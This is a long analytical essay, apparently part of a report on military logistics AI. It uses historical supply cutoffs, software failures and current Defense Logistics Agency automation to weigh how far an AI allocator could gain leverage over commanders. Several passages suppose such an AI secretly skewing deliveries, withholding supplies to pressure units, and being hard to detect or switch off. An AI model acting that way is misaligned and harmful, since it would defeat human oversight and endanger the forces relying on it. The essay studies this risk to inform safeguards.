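The fastest collapse happened in Afghanistan, where the supplier wasn't demanding anything. In February 2020, the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw its forces and contractors from the country. The contractors did most of the maintenance on the Afghan air force's newer American aircraft, including its UH-60 Black Hawk helicopters.

In April 2021, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the US government's watchdog for the war, published a warning from American air advisers that without contractors, none of the Afghan air force's aircraft types could stay effective in combat for more than a few months. SIGAR reported in July that the share of Black Hawks ready to fly had dropped from 77 per cent in April and May to 39 per cent in June, before Kabul fell on 15 August.

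The contractors' departure was only part of the reason. Afghan commanders also used aircraft more as the Taliban advanced, and every type was flying at least 25 per cent beyond its recommended maintenance intervals. Contractors tried to help Afghan mechanics by video from abroad, but this was a poor substitute for having them there.

American choices years earlier had made the Afghan force more dependent. Afghan mechanics could do most of the work on their old Russian-designed Mi-17 helicopters. The United States replaced many of these with Black Hawks, partly to stop buying Russian parts. The Afghans hadn't had time to learn to maintain the new helicopters.

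SIGAR later concluded that the withdrawal of troops and contractors was the single most important factor in the collapse of the Afghan forces. The withdrawal hurt morale as well as the supply of parts, because soldiers who no longer expected air support or resupply had less reason to hold an outpost. Once the government had fallen, the Americans had nobody left to influence. An allocator would likewise lose its leverage over a commander if withholding supplies caused his force to collapse.

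### The pauses in aid to Ukraine in 2025

The March 2025 pause was much closer to ordinary bargaining. On 28 February, President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky argued in front of cameras at the White House. On 3 March, the United States paused military aid, and within two days it restricted the intelligence it shared. It wanted Ukraine to commit to peace talks on terms Trump was pushing.

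The next day, Zelensky called the argument regrettable and said he was ready to negotiate. On 11 March, at talks in Saudi Arabia, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and Washington restored aid and intelligence sharing, ending the eight-day episode.

During a week without deliveries, Ukraine could still draw on its depots, its own production and European aid. Losing intelligence had a more immediate effect, since a missile crew can't stockpile the locations of future targets. During the pause, Russian forces retook most of the ground that Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. Some Ukrainians blamed the missing intelligence, but the Russians had been attacking the only good supply road there for weeks, so Ukraine might have lost the ground anyway.

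The demand was also easy to accept. Ukraine could agree to a ceasefire in a single statement, and it gave up little by agreeing unless Russia also agreed, which Russia didn't. If Washington had demanded that Ukraine abandon territory, eight days would probably not have been enough to get it to agree.

In July, the Pentagon held up another shipment but made no public demand of Kyiv, so the pause put pressure on Ukraine without giving it any way to comply. Both pauses gave Ukraine and its European allies another reason to make more weapons themselves, though by the end of the summer the allies were also paying for American weapons for Ukraine. They had few alternatives to American missiles such as the Patriot's interceptors.

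### The F-35 and its logistics software

The countries that fly the F-35, a stealth fighter built by the American company Lockheed Martin, share one supply system. This system is the closest of these cases to an AI with sustainment authority, because software affects which aircraft a squadron considers fit to fly and how the squadron gets parts for those that aren't.

The original program is the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS). When an F-35 lands, maintainers load its flight data into ALIS, which lists the faults, gives repair instructions, and orders parts. ALIS also keeps an electronic logbook for many parts, recording where each one has been and how much life it has left, and it supports mission planning and training. Each squadron's servers connect to a central server in its own country, which connects to a main unit that Lockheed Martin runs in Fort Worth, Texas.

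In 2016, GAO warned that this structure had no backup and that a failure at the national server or in Fort Worth could take the whole American fleet offline. In 2020, it described smaller, everyday failures. When a part arrived with a missing or faulty electronic record, ALIS could signal that the aircraft shouldn't fly even though mechanics knew the part was sound. Squadron leaders sometimes flew anyway. One Air Force unit estimated that it spent more than 45,000 hours a year on extra tasks and manual workarounds.

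These bad records are the finding most relevant to leverage, because a gap in a database was enough to ground an aircraft without anyone withholding a part or disabling the aircraft. Deliberate gaps would look much the same as accidental ones. But ALIS's power was limited, because squadron leaders could and did overrule it when it listed an aircraft as unfit.

In January 2020, the Pentagon announced a replacement for ALIS, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). It would run on newer hardware, use cloud computing, and give the government more control over the software and data. The Pentagon planned to finish the replacement by the end of 2022, but squadrons were still using ALIS software after that date, some of it on ODIN hardware. Replacing ALIS took years longer than planned even though the customer, the contractor and Congress all wanted it gone. This supports the premise that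 taking authority back would be slow (premise 4), although here the delay kept a bad program in use and nobody was using that program to exert pressure.

#### Parts and technical data

Countries that fly the F-35 share a global pool of spare parts instead of each keeping a complete stock. A part in a Norwegian or Australian warehouse may go to another country's squadron. Pooling is efficient for the same reason that two squadrons sharing 20 spares did better than two with ten each. But it leaves each country with fewer parts of its own if the others cut it off.

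GAO has repeatedly found the pool of F-35 spare parts short and poorly tracked. Between May and November 2018, shortages kept American F-35s from flying nearly 30 per cent of the time. GAO reported in 2023 that contractors had recorded the loss of more than a million parts since 2018, worth over $85 million, and that the Pentagon's F-35 office had reviewed less than 2 per cent of them. The Pentagon relied largely on the contractors' records to know what was in the pool, and an auditor checking whether deliveries had been secretly skewed would have had to start with the same records.

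Repair was also behind schedule. In March 2023, about 55 per cent of American F-35s could perform at least one of their missions, and more than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair. When nearly half the aircraft are unavailable in normal times, a country that got slightly worse service than the others would struggle to prove it.

The United States has great power over foreign F-35 users, but it depends on Lockheed Martin itself. When the F-35 programme began, the Pentagon left most of the jet's long-term support to the contractor and didn't secure all the *technical data* (the drawings, specifications and instructions for repairing or making parts) that it would need to take over. GAO listed this among the reasons why the military still depended heavily on contractors. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the air force, said that failing to obtain the data had been "acquisition malpractice"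 and had created a perpetual monopoly.

Foreign users of the F-35 also need *mission data files*, which the aircraft's computers use to recognise particular radars and missiles. Laboratories in the United States, some with foreign staff, produce most of these files. An F-35 with an old file can still take off, but its pilot will know less about new threats.

#### The "kill switch" debate

After the March pause in aid to Ukraine, European politicians and journalists asked whether the United States could switch off European F-35s remotely. A spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt told the newspaper *Bild* that a kill switch was more than a rumour, but that it would be easier to ground the aircraft through the mission-planning system. Rasmus Jarlov, a Danish member of parliament, said he regretted supporting his country's purchase of the jets. He imagined the United States demanding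 Greenland and threatening to disable Denmark's weapons.

The Pentagon's F-35 office and Lockheed Martin both denied that the jet had a kill switch, and Belgium's chief of defence said it wasn't a remote-controlled aircraft. Nobody produced evidence of a switch, and a secret one would be risky for the Americans themselves, because an enemy might find it.

But these denials only addressed whether the aircraft has a kill switch. A government that controls software updates, mission data and most of the parts doesn't need one, because it can let the fleet decline and blame a backlog. No one knows how fast the decline would be, since no country has had to keep operating F-35s without American support. The aircraft would probably fly for a while on the parts already in them and on local stocks, then become unusable one by one as parts failed. Israel is in a better position than most, because it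 negotiated the right to install some of its own systems and do more of its own maintenance.

The shared pool can also make it hard for a supplier to put pressure on one customer. In September 2024, the United Kingdom suspended some arms export licences for Israel but made an exception for F-35 parts going into the pool. Ministers said that they couldn't keep those parts from Israel without disrupting the fleet worldwide, and the High Court upheld the exception in June 2025. British firms make parts for every F-35, but they don't decide where a part goes once it's in the pool.

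In 2019, the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying the Russian S-400 air-defence system. Turkey did not receive the jets it had ordered, but it kept the S-400.

Some buyers reconsidered the F-35 in 2025. Portugal's defence minister questioned whether it was still a safe choice, Canada reviewed its order, and Spain chose to look at European aircraft instead. Price and domestic politics also influenced these decisions. Most countries that already flew the F-35 kept it, and several ordered more. A fighter fleet lasts for decades, so a buyer that loses trust in its supplier can seldom reduce its dependence quickly.

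### The US military's right to repair

The US armed forces face a milder version of the same problem with their own contractors. Soldiers and sailors sometimes can't fix their equipment because the manufacturer holds the manuals, software or designs, so they wait for a company technician or ship the item back. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said the army could make a small control knob for the Black Hawk helicopter for about $15, but the manufacturer would sell only the whole assembly, for $47,000.

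Under existing rules, the government can generally use delivered data needed for operation, maintenance, installation or training without restriction, even if the contractor developed the item at its own expense. Detailed manufacturing data is the important exception. But the government only gets the data that its contract requires the company to deliver, and many older contracts required too little. Buying the missing data later is expensive because only one company can sell it.

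In April 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the army to seek right-to-repair terms in new and existing contracts. The Senate and the House then each included a version in their drafts of the annual defence act. The Senate's version would have required contractors to provide, on fair terms, what the military needed for repairs. Supporters included Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, Tim Sheehy, a Republican, and the White House. Industry groups argued that it would expose trade secrets, discourage commercial firms from selling to the Pentagon and lead to unsafe repairs.

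The final act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, included neither version. The older rules stayed in place, so the military's ability to repair its equipment still depended on each contract. The contractors kept their position even though their customer was the world's largest military and had support from both parties. Their advantage doesn't require a threat or a hidden skew, and it has lasted for decades, longer than most of the supply cuts in this section. The government could end much of it by changing the law or paying for the data, but it has usually decided that the price was too high.

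### Why cutting supplies so often fails

Forces declined faster when they needed more of the supplier's work every day. The Afghan Black Hawks declined within weeks because they depended on skilled contractors, whose labour can't be stockpiled. Iran and Turkey had trained mechanics, stocks and aircraft to strip for parts, so their decline took years. For the same reason, losing intelligence or software would weaken a client sooner than losing spare parts, unless it had copies it could run itself.

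Clients adapted where they had time, money and another seller. The replacements were often worse than what they had lost. Smuggled parts cost more, and a new arms industry can take decades to build. But a client can refuse a demand without recovering completely, as long as it can keep going until the supplier decides the dispute is more trouble than it is worth, as Congress did with Turkey.

Supply cuts also failed when the demand involved something the client valued more than its equipment. Turkey would not make concessions on Cyprus in exchange for aircraft parts. Ukraine did give way in March 2025, but over a ceasefire that it could accept in a day and that would bind it only if Russia agreed. With Rhee, the Americans found it easier to prevent an attack than to obtain cooperation. This supports the earlier point that control of supplies is better at stopping an action than at causing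 one, which weakens premise 5, that whoever can deny supplies can turn that power into influence.

The most successful suppliers could offer benefits as well as withhold supplies. Rhee wanted 20 divisions and a treaty, and Zelensky wanted aid restored. Both could reasonably expect the United States to deliver at least part of what it offered, because it was a government with a reputation to protect and its own interest in their survival. An AI system that controlled fuel deliveries could make the same kind of offer, but a commander would have much less reason to believe it.

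Famous cases may make a supplier's leverage look weaker than it is. If a client gives way after a private hint, there is no embargo to write about, and if it never asks for something because it expects a refusal, the supplier doesn't even need to hint. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, found that threats of economic sanctions succeeded more often than sanctions that governments actually imposed, so a study of only imposed sanctions would miss many successes. Studies of cutoffs in spare parts probably have the same gap. We know about the limits on Rhee's ammunition in such detail only because the State Department published its secret telegrams decades later.

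The selection of cases can also exaggerate the effects of dependence. The Afghan collapse is famous because it was so quick, and people cite it as proof of what dependence does. Many other forces have lost a foreign supplier and kept going without attracting much attention. The cases here also share one supplier, the United States, where disputes between Congress and the president gave some clients hope that a cutoff wouldn't last. A supplier without such public disputes might have had more leverage over Turkey.

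## How organisations cope when supplies or logistics software are cut off

Turkey and Iran had years to adjust after losing their supplier of aircraft parts, but an army in battle or a food distributor may have only days. There are good records of how people cope with two kinds of sudden loss, interdiction (attacks meant to stop supplies from reaching an enemy's forces) and failures of logistics software. The people affected soon knew what had happened and could respond, so these cases are evidence about how long leverage lasts.

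### Operation Strangle

In early 1944, two German armies were holding the Allies south of Rome. The Tenth Army defended the mountains around Cassino, and the Fourteenth Army surrounded the Allied beachhead at Anzio. Allied air commanders proposed to cut off both armies' supplies. The directive of 19 March, quoted in the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, aimed to make it "impracticable" for the Germans to maintain and operate their forces in central Italy. Henry Maitland Wilson, the supreme commander in the Mediterranean, hoped this would force the Germans to retreat far to the north by the end of April.

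The Allies planned to cut every railway 100 miles or more behind the front. Trains brought 85 to 90 per cent of the two German armies' supplies to their main depots, and Allied intelligence believed the Germans had too few trucks to carry the supplies that far.

The bombers did cut the railways. According to *Aerial Interdiction* (Mark, 1994), a US Air Force history based largely on German supply records, about ten wagonloads a day reached the right station for the Tenth Army from early February to late March, and about 24 got only part of the way. In the month after 24 March, fewer than two a day reached the right station and about 21 stopped short.

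Allied fighter-bombers then hunted the trucks, so the Germans had to drive at night. In mid-April the Fourteenth Army's supply trucks could carry 2,226 tons at once, and its divisions needed 980 tons a day. With a two-day round trip, the trucks could have delivered enough, about 1,100 tons a day. Driving only at night, they took four days and could deliver about 555 tons a day. By 8 May the round trip took six nights, and they could deliver only about 390. The attackers had cut the army's delivery capacity by almost two-thirds, mainly by slowing its trucks, much as slow repairs caused most of the damage in the example of the two squadrons.

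The Germans still didn't retreat, partly because they needed less than the Allies thought. The planners probably worked from an estimate of 4,500 tons a day for both armies, but Mark's figures from German records come to about 2,850, including some for stockpiling. Military traffic also took up only a small part of the railways' normal capacity, so engineers could get useful trains through by reopening a line for a few hours at night. Small ships carried another 400 to 600 tons a day. Above all, the front was quiet. Ira Eaker, the American commander of the Allied air forces in the theatre, complained in April that the ground troops weren't making the Germans use up their ammunition.

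German quartermasters also rationed supplies strictly, which set one army against the other. On 3 April the army group told the Fourteenth Army that it would deliver only two-thirds of its supplies, because the Tenth Army needed the trucks more. By the end of the month the army group was delivering 7 per cent. The Fourteenth Army fetched most of its supplies itself, partly with vehicles its reserve divisions needed for moving troops. It kept going for weeks with little delivered by the army group because it had its own trucks and knew where the depots were.

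Historians disagree about how short of supplies the armies were. In the RAND study *Operation STRANGLE (Italy, Spring 1944)*, Sallagar (1972) concluded that there were "no critical supply shortages". The two armies' combined stock of ammunition rose from 32,743 to 37,456 tons during the operation, enough for 30 days at the rate they later used it. Mark objects that the winter's fighting had emptied their depots before the operation began, and that a defeated army's consumption is a poor measure of what it needed. German staffs wanted about three standard loads of ammunition per weapon before a major battle, and the Tenth Army had about one and a half. Staffs tend to ask for more than they need, as the American armies in France did that autumn. But the Tenth Army's fuel also fell from 3,129 to 1,809 tons, which is harder to dismiss, so Mark's argument is stronger.

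The shortage mattered once the Allies attacked on 11 May. Sallagar thinks the bombing's main contribution was to paralyse the Germans' tactical mobility, their ability to shift units around the battlefield. Another RAND paper explains that units on the move can be a better target than their supplies, because a unit needs far more road or rail capacity to move than to receive a day's supplies, and an army can stockpile supplies but not mobility. "Paralyse" is a little strong, since German reserves did arrive, though piecemeal, and one division that marched by day under heavy air attack still arrived in time to keep the Tenth Army's escape route open.

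Fifty-three days of bombing alone did not dislodge the Germans. Rome fell on 4 June, after a ground offensive in which the Allies outnumbered them by more than three to one at the point of attack. Similarly, according to RAND's *Soviet Interdiction Operations, 1941-1945* (1970), there is no sign that a lack of supplies or reinforcements was the main cause of any major German defeat on the Eastern Front, except possibly Stalingrad.

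An allocator that cut deliveries to a quiet sector would probably get the same result. The unit there would use less, draw on its stocks and fetch what it could. It would become weaker, but it wouldn't have to obey. It would urgently need supplies only when fighting resumed, and the allocator usually wouldn't control when that happened.

### German oil

In May 1944 the Allies began bombing the plants that made synthetic fuel from coal, which were Germany's only source of aviation petrol. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the plants' output fell from an average of 316,000 tons a month when the attacks began to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Their output of aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April to 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September.

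Mark notes that German field armies went on getting their usual fuel shipments from stocks until August. But consumption exceeded production from May onwards, and the stocks were practically gone within six months. The air force shortened pilot training and cut the running-in time for new engines from two hours to half an hour. In December, Germany attacked in the Ardennes without enough fuel, counting on capturing Allied stocks, and lost many tank units when they ran out of fuel. Early in 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula to stop the Russians, but the tanks had no petrol and the Russians overran them.

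Germany's fuel shortage was caused partly by bombing and partly by the loss of imports. Romania and Hungary had supplied about a quarter of its liquid fuel in 1943, and Soviet troops occupied the Romanian oil fields in August 1944.

The Germans had coped much better with an earlier attack on ball bearings. In August 1943, American bombers hit the plants at Schweinfurt, the centre of an area that made about half the country's bearings. Production there fell to 35 per cent of its former level in September. After a second raid in October, the Americans stayed away for four months because they had lost too many aircraft. The Germans used the time to disperse production, redesigned equipment to take other types of bearing, and drew on large stocks. The Survey found no evidence of a measurable effect on essential war production.

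Fuel had no such substitutes. Nothing else would run an aircraft engine, and a synthetic oil plant was too large and complicated to split up quickly. Germany put as many as 350,000 men to work on repairing, dispersing and rebuilding the plants. At Leuna, the largest plant, they restored some production about ten days after the first raid and two days after the third. But bombers attacked Leuna 22 times in a year and held its average output to 9 per cent of capacity.

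Where the Germans could, they passed shortages on to civilians. The oil plants also produced most of the nitrogen Germany needed for fertiliser and explosives. Farmers got 54 per cent of the supply in 1943–44 and were due to get 25 per cent the next year, then nothing. Cutting their share protected ammunition production until the end of 1944. *War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2025) describes the same pattern in Britain and Germany, whose governments shifted the burden of blockade and bombing onto civilians. An army that has priority over civilians can therefore draw on civilian supplies as well as the stocks in its own depots.

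The contrast between Leuna and Schweinfurt matters for premise 4, that recovery is slow, because a shortage lasts if whoever caused it can respond to each repair. A system that still schedules deliveries can do this more easily than a bomber fleet, for example by moving a unit down the list again each time its officers find another source of fuel. But a ministry can revoke the system's access to its depots, an option the Germans did not have against the bombers. The next question is how hard it is to do without the system.

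### Maersk by hand

On 27 June 2017, the NotPetya malware knocked out nearly all the computer systems of Maersk, the Danish shipping group. NotPetya posed as ransomware but mainly destroyed data. It had spread through the update service of a Ukrainian accounting program, and Maersk was not its intended target.

The recovery figures come from Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who spoke at Davos the following January. iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection* reports that the company had "no IT" for ten days while it reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications. Snabe said this would normally take six months. In remarks quoted by Ti Insight, he said that volume fell by only 20 per cent and that staff handled the other 80 per cent manually. SecurityWeek puts the cost at $250 million to $300 million.

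If Snabe's figures are accurate, losing a fifth of the volume for ten days is equivalent to losing two days' business, a small loss for a company that had no computers. But he was telling a success story to an audience of executives, and an average can hide worse disruption at individual sites. Some port terminals closed for days, and trucks queued outside them with nowhere to deliver their containers.

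Employees improvised the manual work. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* (2018) that they took bookings through personal email and WhatsApp. They could do this because they knew the trade and their customers, and because the ships' computers weren't infected, so the ships kept sailing.

Restoring the network also took luck. About 150 servers held copies of the directory that controlled who could log in to what, but they constantly synchronised with one another, and the malware wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected. Readers of the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog (2019) took the power cut as a reason to keep backups offline. The case for offline backups also applies to supply records. If forty depots hold live copies of one database, an error reaches all forty, and none can be used to check the others.

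### A distributor switches itself off

United Natural Foods supplies about 30,000 grocery stores in North America and is the main distributor for Whole Foods. On 5 June 2025, it detected intruders in its network and took its order-management systems offline. Grocery Dive reports that the company switched to manual processes. By 10 June, Fortune (2025) had published a photograph of empty shelves at a Whole Foods in New York. Grocers hold only a few days' supply of fresh food, so a failure at a supplier soon affects shoppers.

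UNFI restored electronic ordering and invoicing by late June, The Record reported. On 16 July its chief executive said operations were back to normal (Distribution Strategy Group, *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025*, 2025). Deliveries were still somewhat uneven between warehouses, according to Progressive Grocer's *UNFI Revises Fiscal 2025 Outlook Following Cyberattack*.

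UNFI's sales for the quarter were $7.7 billion, 5.6 per cent less than a year earlier, and the company said they would have grown without the attack (Grocery Dive's *UNFI reports solid results as it recovers from cyberattack*). The drop overstates the damage because the quarter a year earlier had 14 weeks instead of 13. Sales per week rose by nearly 2 per cent. The attack reduced the company's sales and profit, but the company didn't lose its customers.

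This case is closer than Maersk's to what a ministry would face if it distrusted its logistics system, because the company chose to take its own software offline. It accepted several weeks of lower sales and higher costs to get rid of an intruder. The company could then switch the same software back on, but a ministry that had caught its allocator skewing deliveries would need a different program. The Pentagon's attempt to replace the F-35's logistics software took years, and a ministry in that position would have to work by hand, or with a crude substitute, for much longer than Maersk did.

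Restoring the software doesn't immediately restore the supplies either, as the squadron's delayed recovery in the spare-parts example showed.

The clearest military case is the February 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, an American company that processes prescription claims, which disrupted military pharmacies worldwide. The US military health system told the pharmacies to fill prescriptions by hand and prioritise urgent ones. They had the drugs in stock and pharmacists who knew which patients couldn't wait. Comparable public accounts of a failed fuel or ammunition system are hard to find, and armed forces have good reason to keep such failures secret.

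### What manual work requires

Stocks let an organisation keep working for a while after supplies are cut off, but somebody has to know where they are. The Fourteenth Army's officers knew which depots to drive to, whereas Iran's F-14 mechanics couldn't always find the parts they had. A paper list or a local spreadsheet would be enough for a few days, until deliveries and consumption made it out of date.

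Staff matter at least as much. Manual allocation requires clerks who can estimate a brigade's needs without a forecast, and officers with the authority to settle disputes over the result. It also requires more people, since one planner with software may do the work of several without it. If the army has cut those posts, retraining the remaining planner won't restore the lost capacity.

A fallback must also be separate from the system it replaces. Radios, telephones and trucks that work without the network all help. Even an army with enough clerks to handle supply by hand would have a serious problem if its fuel pumps opened only on an electronic authorisation.

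Automation tends to erode these fallbacks, because cutting their cost is much of the reason to automate. Better forecasts let an organisation hold less stock, and a shared database makes local lists look redundant. These changes save an army money in peacetime, but they also shorten the time it could keep operating after switching a system off.

### Whether skills fade

The best evidence on whether people keep their skills when software does the work comes from outside the military. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation partly switched off. Their instrument scanning and aircraft handling had held up fairly well, even though they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out what to do next and recognising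 failed instruments. Supply planning depends mostly on mental skills like these, because a planner has to keep track of where the trucks are and notice when a stock figure can't be right.

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2018) describes a case closer to logistics, in which an accounting firm stopped using a program that had managed clients' fixed assets for years. Employees found that they no longer understood parts of the work well enough to do them themselves, and had to relearn them. They had little chance to notice this loss while the program was in use.

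There is also some evidence that using AI can weaken people's skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of patients before AI was introduced and in 22 per cent a few months afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, and differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, it appeared within months, much faster than an organisation loses skills through the retirement of a generation of clerks.

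None of these studies tested supply officers, so they don't show how much volume an army could handle by hand after ten years of automated logistics. Maersk's 80 per cent is probably too high an estimate for such an army, because in 2017 its staff still largely made the decisions themselves and used computers to record and transmit them. An organisation whose software had made the decisions would have fewer people who remembered how to make them.

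Practice can slow the decline. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching midshipmen to navigate by the stars, which it had dropped in the 1990s, because the navy had begun to worry about attacks on GPS. An army could likewise run part of an exercise without its logistics network. This takes time and annoys people. The exercise also has to outlast the units' stocks, or the participants will live off what they already have.

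### When nothing appears to be broken

When Maersk's screens went black, staff switched to telephones without anyone having to decide to stop using the computers. An AI system that keeps running but allocates supplies badly gives no such signal, so an organisation may not use its fallback, even if the fallback is excellent.

Bad allocation can go on like this for years. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. Less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, so it ranked Black patients too low. Correcting this would have raised their share of the patients selected for extra help from 18 to 47 per cent. The software had worked as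 designed, without an outage, and the researchers found the bias by comparing its scores with separate records of how ill the patients were.

Complaints don't always help. From 1999 the British Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, which sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. Branch managers protested from early on, but the Post Office trusted the software and prosecuted hundreds of them for theft or false accounting. The High Court ruled only in December 2019 that bugs could have caused the shortfalls. The managers had no independent records to check against Horizon's. Horizon didn't allocate supplies, but a brigade that complained of missing fuel could be in the same position.

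Total tonnage can mislead even a careful outsider about how long supplies will last. During Operation Strangle, Allied analysts reading decoded German supply reports couldn't tell which entry stood for which type of ammunition, so they added up the tons and concluded that the armies had enough for 30 days. Mark calculates that the Tenth Army's critical types would have lasted 18 days. Its total stock had risen slightly since March, but its holdings of nine of the 15 critical types he could compare had fallen. Much of the remaining stock was rifle ammunition and captured Italian shells that fitted few German guns. An allocator could therefore send a division its full tonnage every day and still leave its artillery with little to fire.

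If a headquarters suspects a skew but manual work would move only 80 per cent of the usual volume, switching off the system would immediately cut the army's total deliveries by a fifth. Leaving it on wouldn't reduce the total, since a skew mostly moves supplies from one unit to another. The unit going short would gladly accept the cut, but the others wouldn't. A mild skew could therefore continue for some time after it is discovered, because switching off the system would do more harm than the skew itself.

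An army can stop using its logistics software for some units and keep it for the rest. Officers at F-35 squadrons overruled their software for individual aircraft and kept using it for the others. A headquarters could similarly take one corps off the system, allocate its fuel by hand for a few weeks and compare the results, if it still had the clerks to do it.

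## What AI does now in military logistics and who must approve it

An army can stop using its logistics software more easily if the software has only advised its clerks. Most logistics AI in the American forces still only advises. It forecasts demand, searches records or suggests plans, and people decide who gets what. The main exception is routine purchasing, where software already places thousands of orders a day.

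| System | Data | Output | Who acts on it | Level of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Logistics Agency, scripted bots | Purchasing and delivery records | Reports, notices to suppliers, tidied records | Staff, for whatever the script doesn't cover | Acts alone within fixed rules |
| Defense Logistics Agency, automated ordering | Requests for stock, suppliers' prices | Contract orders | Staff, for orders the software passes to them | Acts alone on routine orders |
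| Marine Corps, Manifest (trial) | Stocks, maintenance records, suppliers | Alternative supply plans | Planners | Advises |
| Army, AIAM (trial) | Digitised repair manuals, stock levels | Repair instructions, fault reports | Mechanics, supervisors, supply clerks | Advises |
| Army, 8th Theater Sustainment Command | Demand over time and distance | What to store near the front | The commander and his staff | Advises |
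| Air Force, PANDA | Aircraft sensor readings, maintenance logs | Warnings that a part may fail | Maintenance planners | Advises |

### Two hundred bots

In September 2026, the Defense Logistics Agency's chief information officer said the agency had nearly 200 "agentic-AI" bots running autonomously, according to Konkel (2026) in *'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*. A program can run autonomously in the modest sense that nobody has to start it by hand, so this need not be the start of the defence ministry story. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that people who debate military AI should name the particular system and its task, and these bots illustrate why.

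The agency has used scripted bots for years. ExecutiveGov's *DLA Uses Bots to Automate Processes*, which seems to date from about 2022, reported more than 120, with about 40 new ones a year. At that rate the agency would have had 200 by about 2024, so the 2026 figure may include many older scripts.

*Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026) describes a team in which employees who know a process well learn some programming and write a bot to handle its repetitive steps, such as routing referrals, notifying suppliers, fetching proof of delivery and cleaning up records after a contract award. In the period for which the team won an award, its bots completed more than 75,000 records in 20 different uses and saved about 18,000 hours, or some 14 minutes a record. The team tests each bot under a range of conditions before deploying it and keeps the test plans for auditors. The bots follow written rules, so an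 auditor can check those rules to see why a bot did something.

An agentic bot works out its own steps towards a goal, which makes it harder to audit. In May 2025 the Defense Logistics Agency was using agentic AI to link about 24 systems behind chatbots meant to cut waiting times, according to GovCIO Media's *Agencies Use AI to Boost Efficiency, Cybersecurity Under White House Mandates*. In February 2026 its chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, told an industry forum that AI systems weren't yet completely trustworthy and should be "a decision enabler, not a decision maker", as Mahoney (2026) reported in *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality*. A month later, in the agency's *A conversation with the chief information officer* (2026), he still described the "digital employee" as a future assistant for existing staff. In August, the head of the agency's new transformation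 centre said a further step would be agents that flag problems for staff, according to Goulait (2026) in *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations*.

None of these accounts describes a bot that chooses which unit gets a scarce part. Most of the 200 bots probably handle paperwork and queries, although an agency might not publicize a more ambitious trial.

The agency's purchasing software has more discretion. Nextgov's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency's end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025) reports about 10,000 automated contract orders a day, and Roberts wanted the software to send fewer of them to a human. Over 250 working days, that comes to 2.5 million orders a year, which is consistent with the agency's statement in Chada's video *The Human-AI Advantage* (2026) that it has automated "millions of acquisition actions". The agency also says in the video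 that people provide the judgement behind mission-critical decisions. Both statements can be true if no single routine order, such as one for bolts, counts as mission-critical.

Buying stock is different from deciding who receives it, but purchases and forecasts both limit what units can receive months later. DLA aimed to raise its "planned support accuracy" for the armed services to 85 per cent by September 2026. Its Troop Support branch, which was helping to meet the target, hoped to move on to more advanced predictive models within a year.

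The agency is also moving all its data into a single cloud environment. Staff can already see inventory records from its warehouses around the world, but they have to search several systems to find them. The transformation centre wants to show these records on one screen, then add data from the armed services and industry. This would help commanders who can't see where their supplies are, but an error in the shared record would reach everyone who uses it.

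### Trials in the Pacific and the motor pool

US Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, is testing Tagup's Manifest platform. To check whether a deployed unit has what it needs, planners currently search several databases and build a spreadsheet, which can take days. According to Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?*, the command wants to find out whether the software can combine the data and produce alternative plans within hours, with figures for each plan's effect on readiness, cost and operational risk. Tagup has loaded more than 4 million vendors and 16 million parts into the platform, and users can question it in plain English.

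Manifest is still small. The trial is a modification to a $2.1 million contract, and only a handful of Marine units were already using the platform. Tagup reports that in medical logistics it cut purchasing costs by 25 per cent and the amount of material handled by 30 per cent, with no loss of readiness. These are the vendor's own figures, and they cover medical supplies, not the theatre-wide planning now on trial. If they are accurate, the Marines may also have less spare stock to fall back on should the software fail.

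A planner using Manifest still chooses the plan, but he chooses from the options the software generates and is unlikely to consider others. He could build his own spreadsheet, but that would take up the days the software was supposed to save.

The army's 8th Theater Sustainment Command, which supplies army forces in the Pacific, uses AI to help decide which supplies to store near the front. Its commander, Major General Gavin Gardner, said in Defense One's *Army using AI, robot boats for Pacific logistics* that the army couldn't afford to store everything there, so it used AI to study demand and store the right things. He described the aim as "better-informed decisions", so the software advises, but he didn't say how often his staff reject its advice. Supplies stored in the wrong country may need weeks at sea to reach the right one, so a bad recommendation can take longer to correct than it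 would at a depot with a railway.

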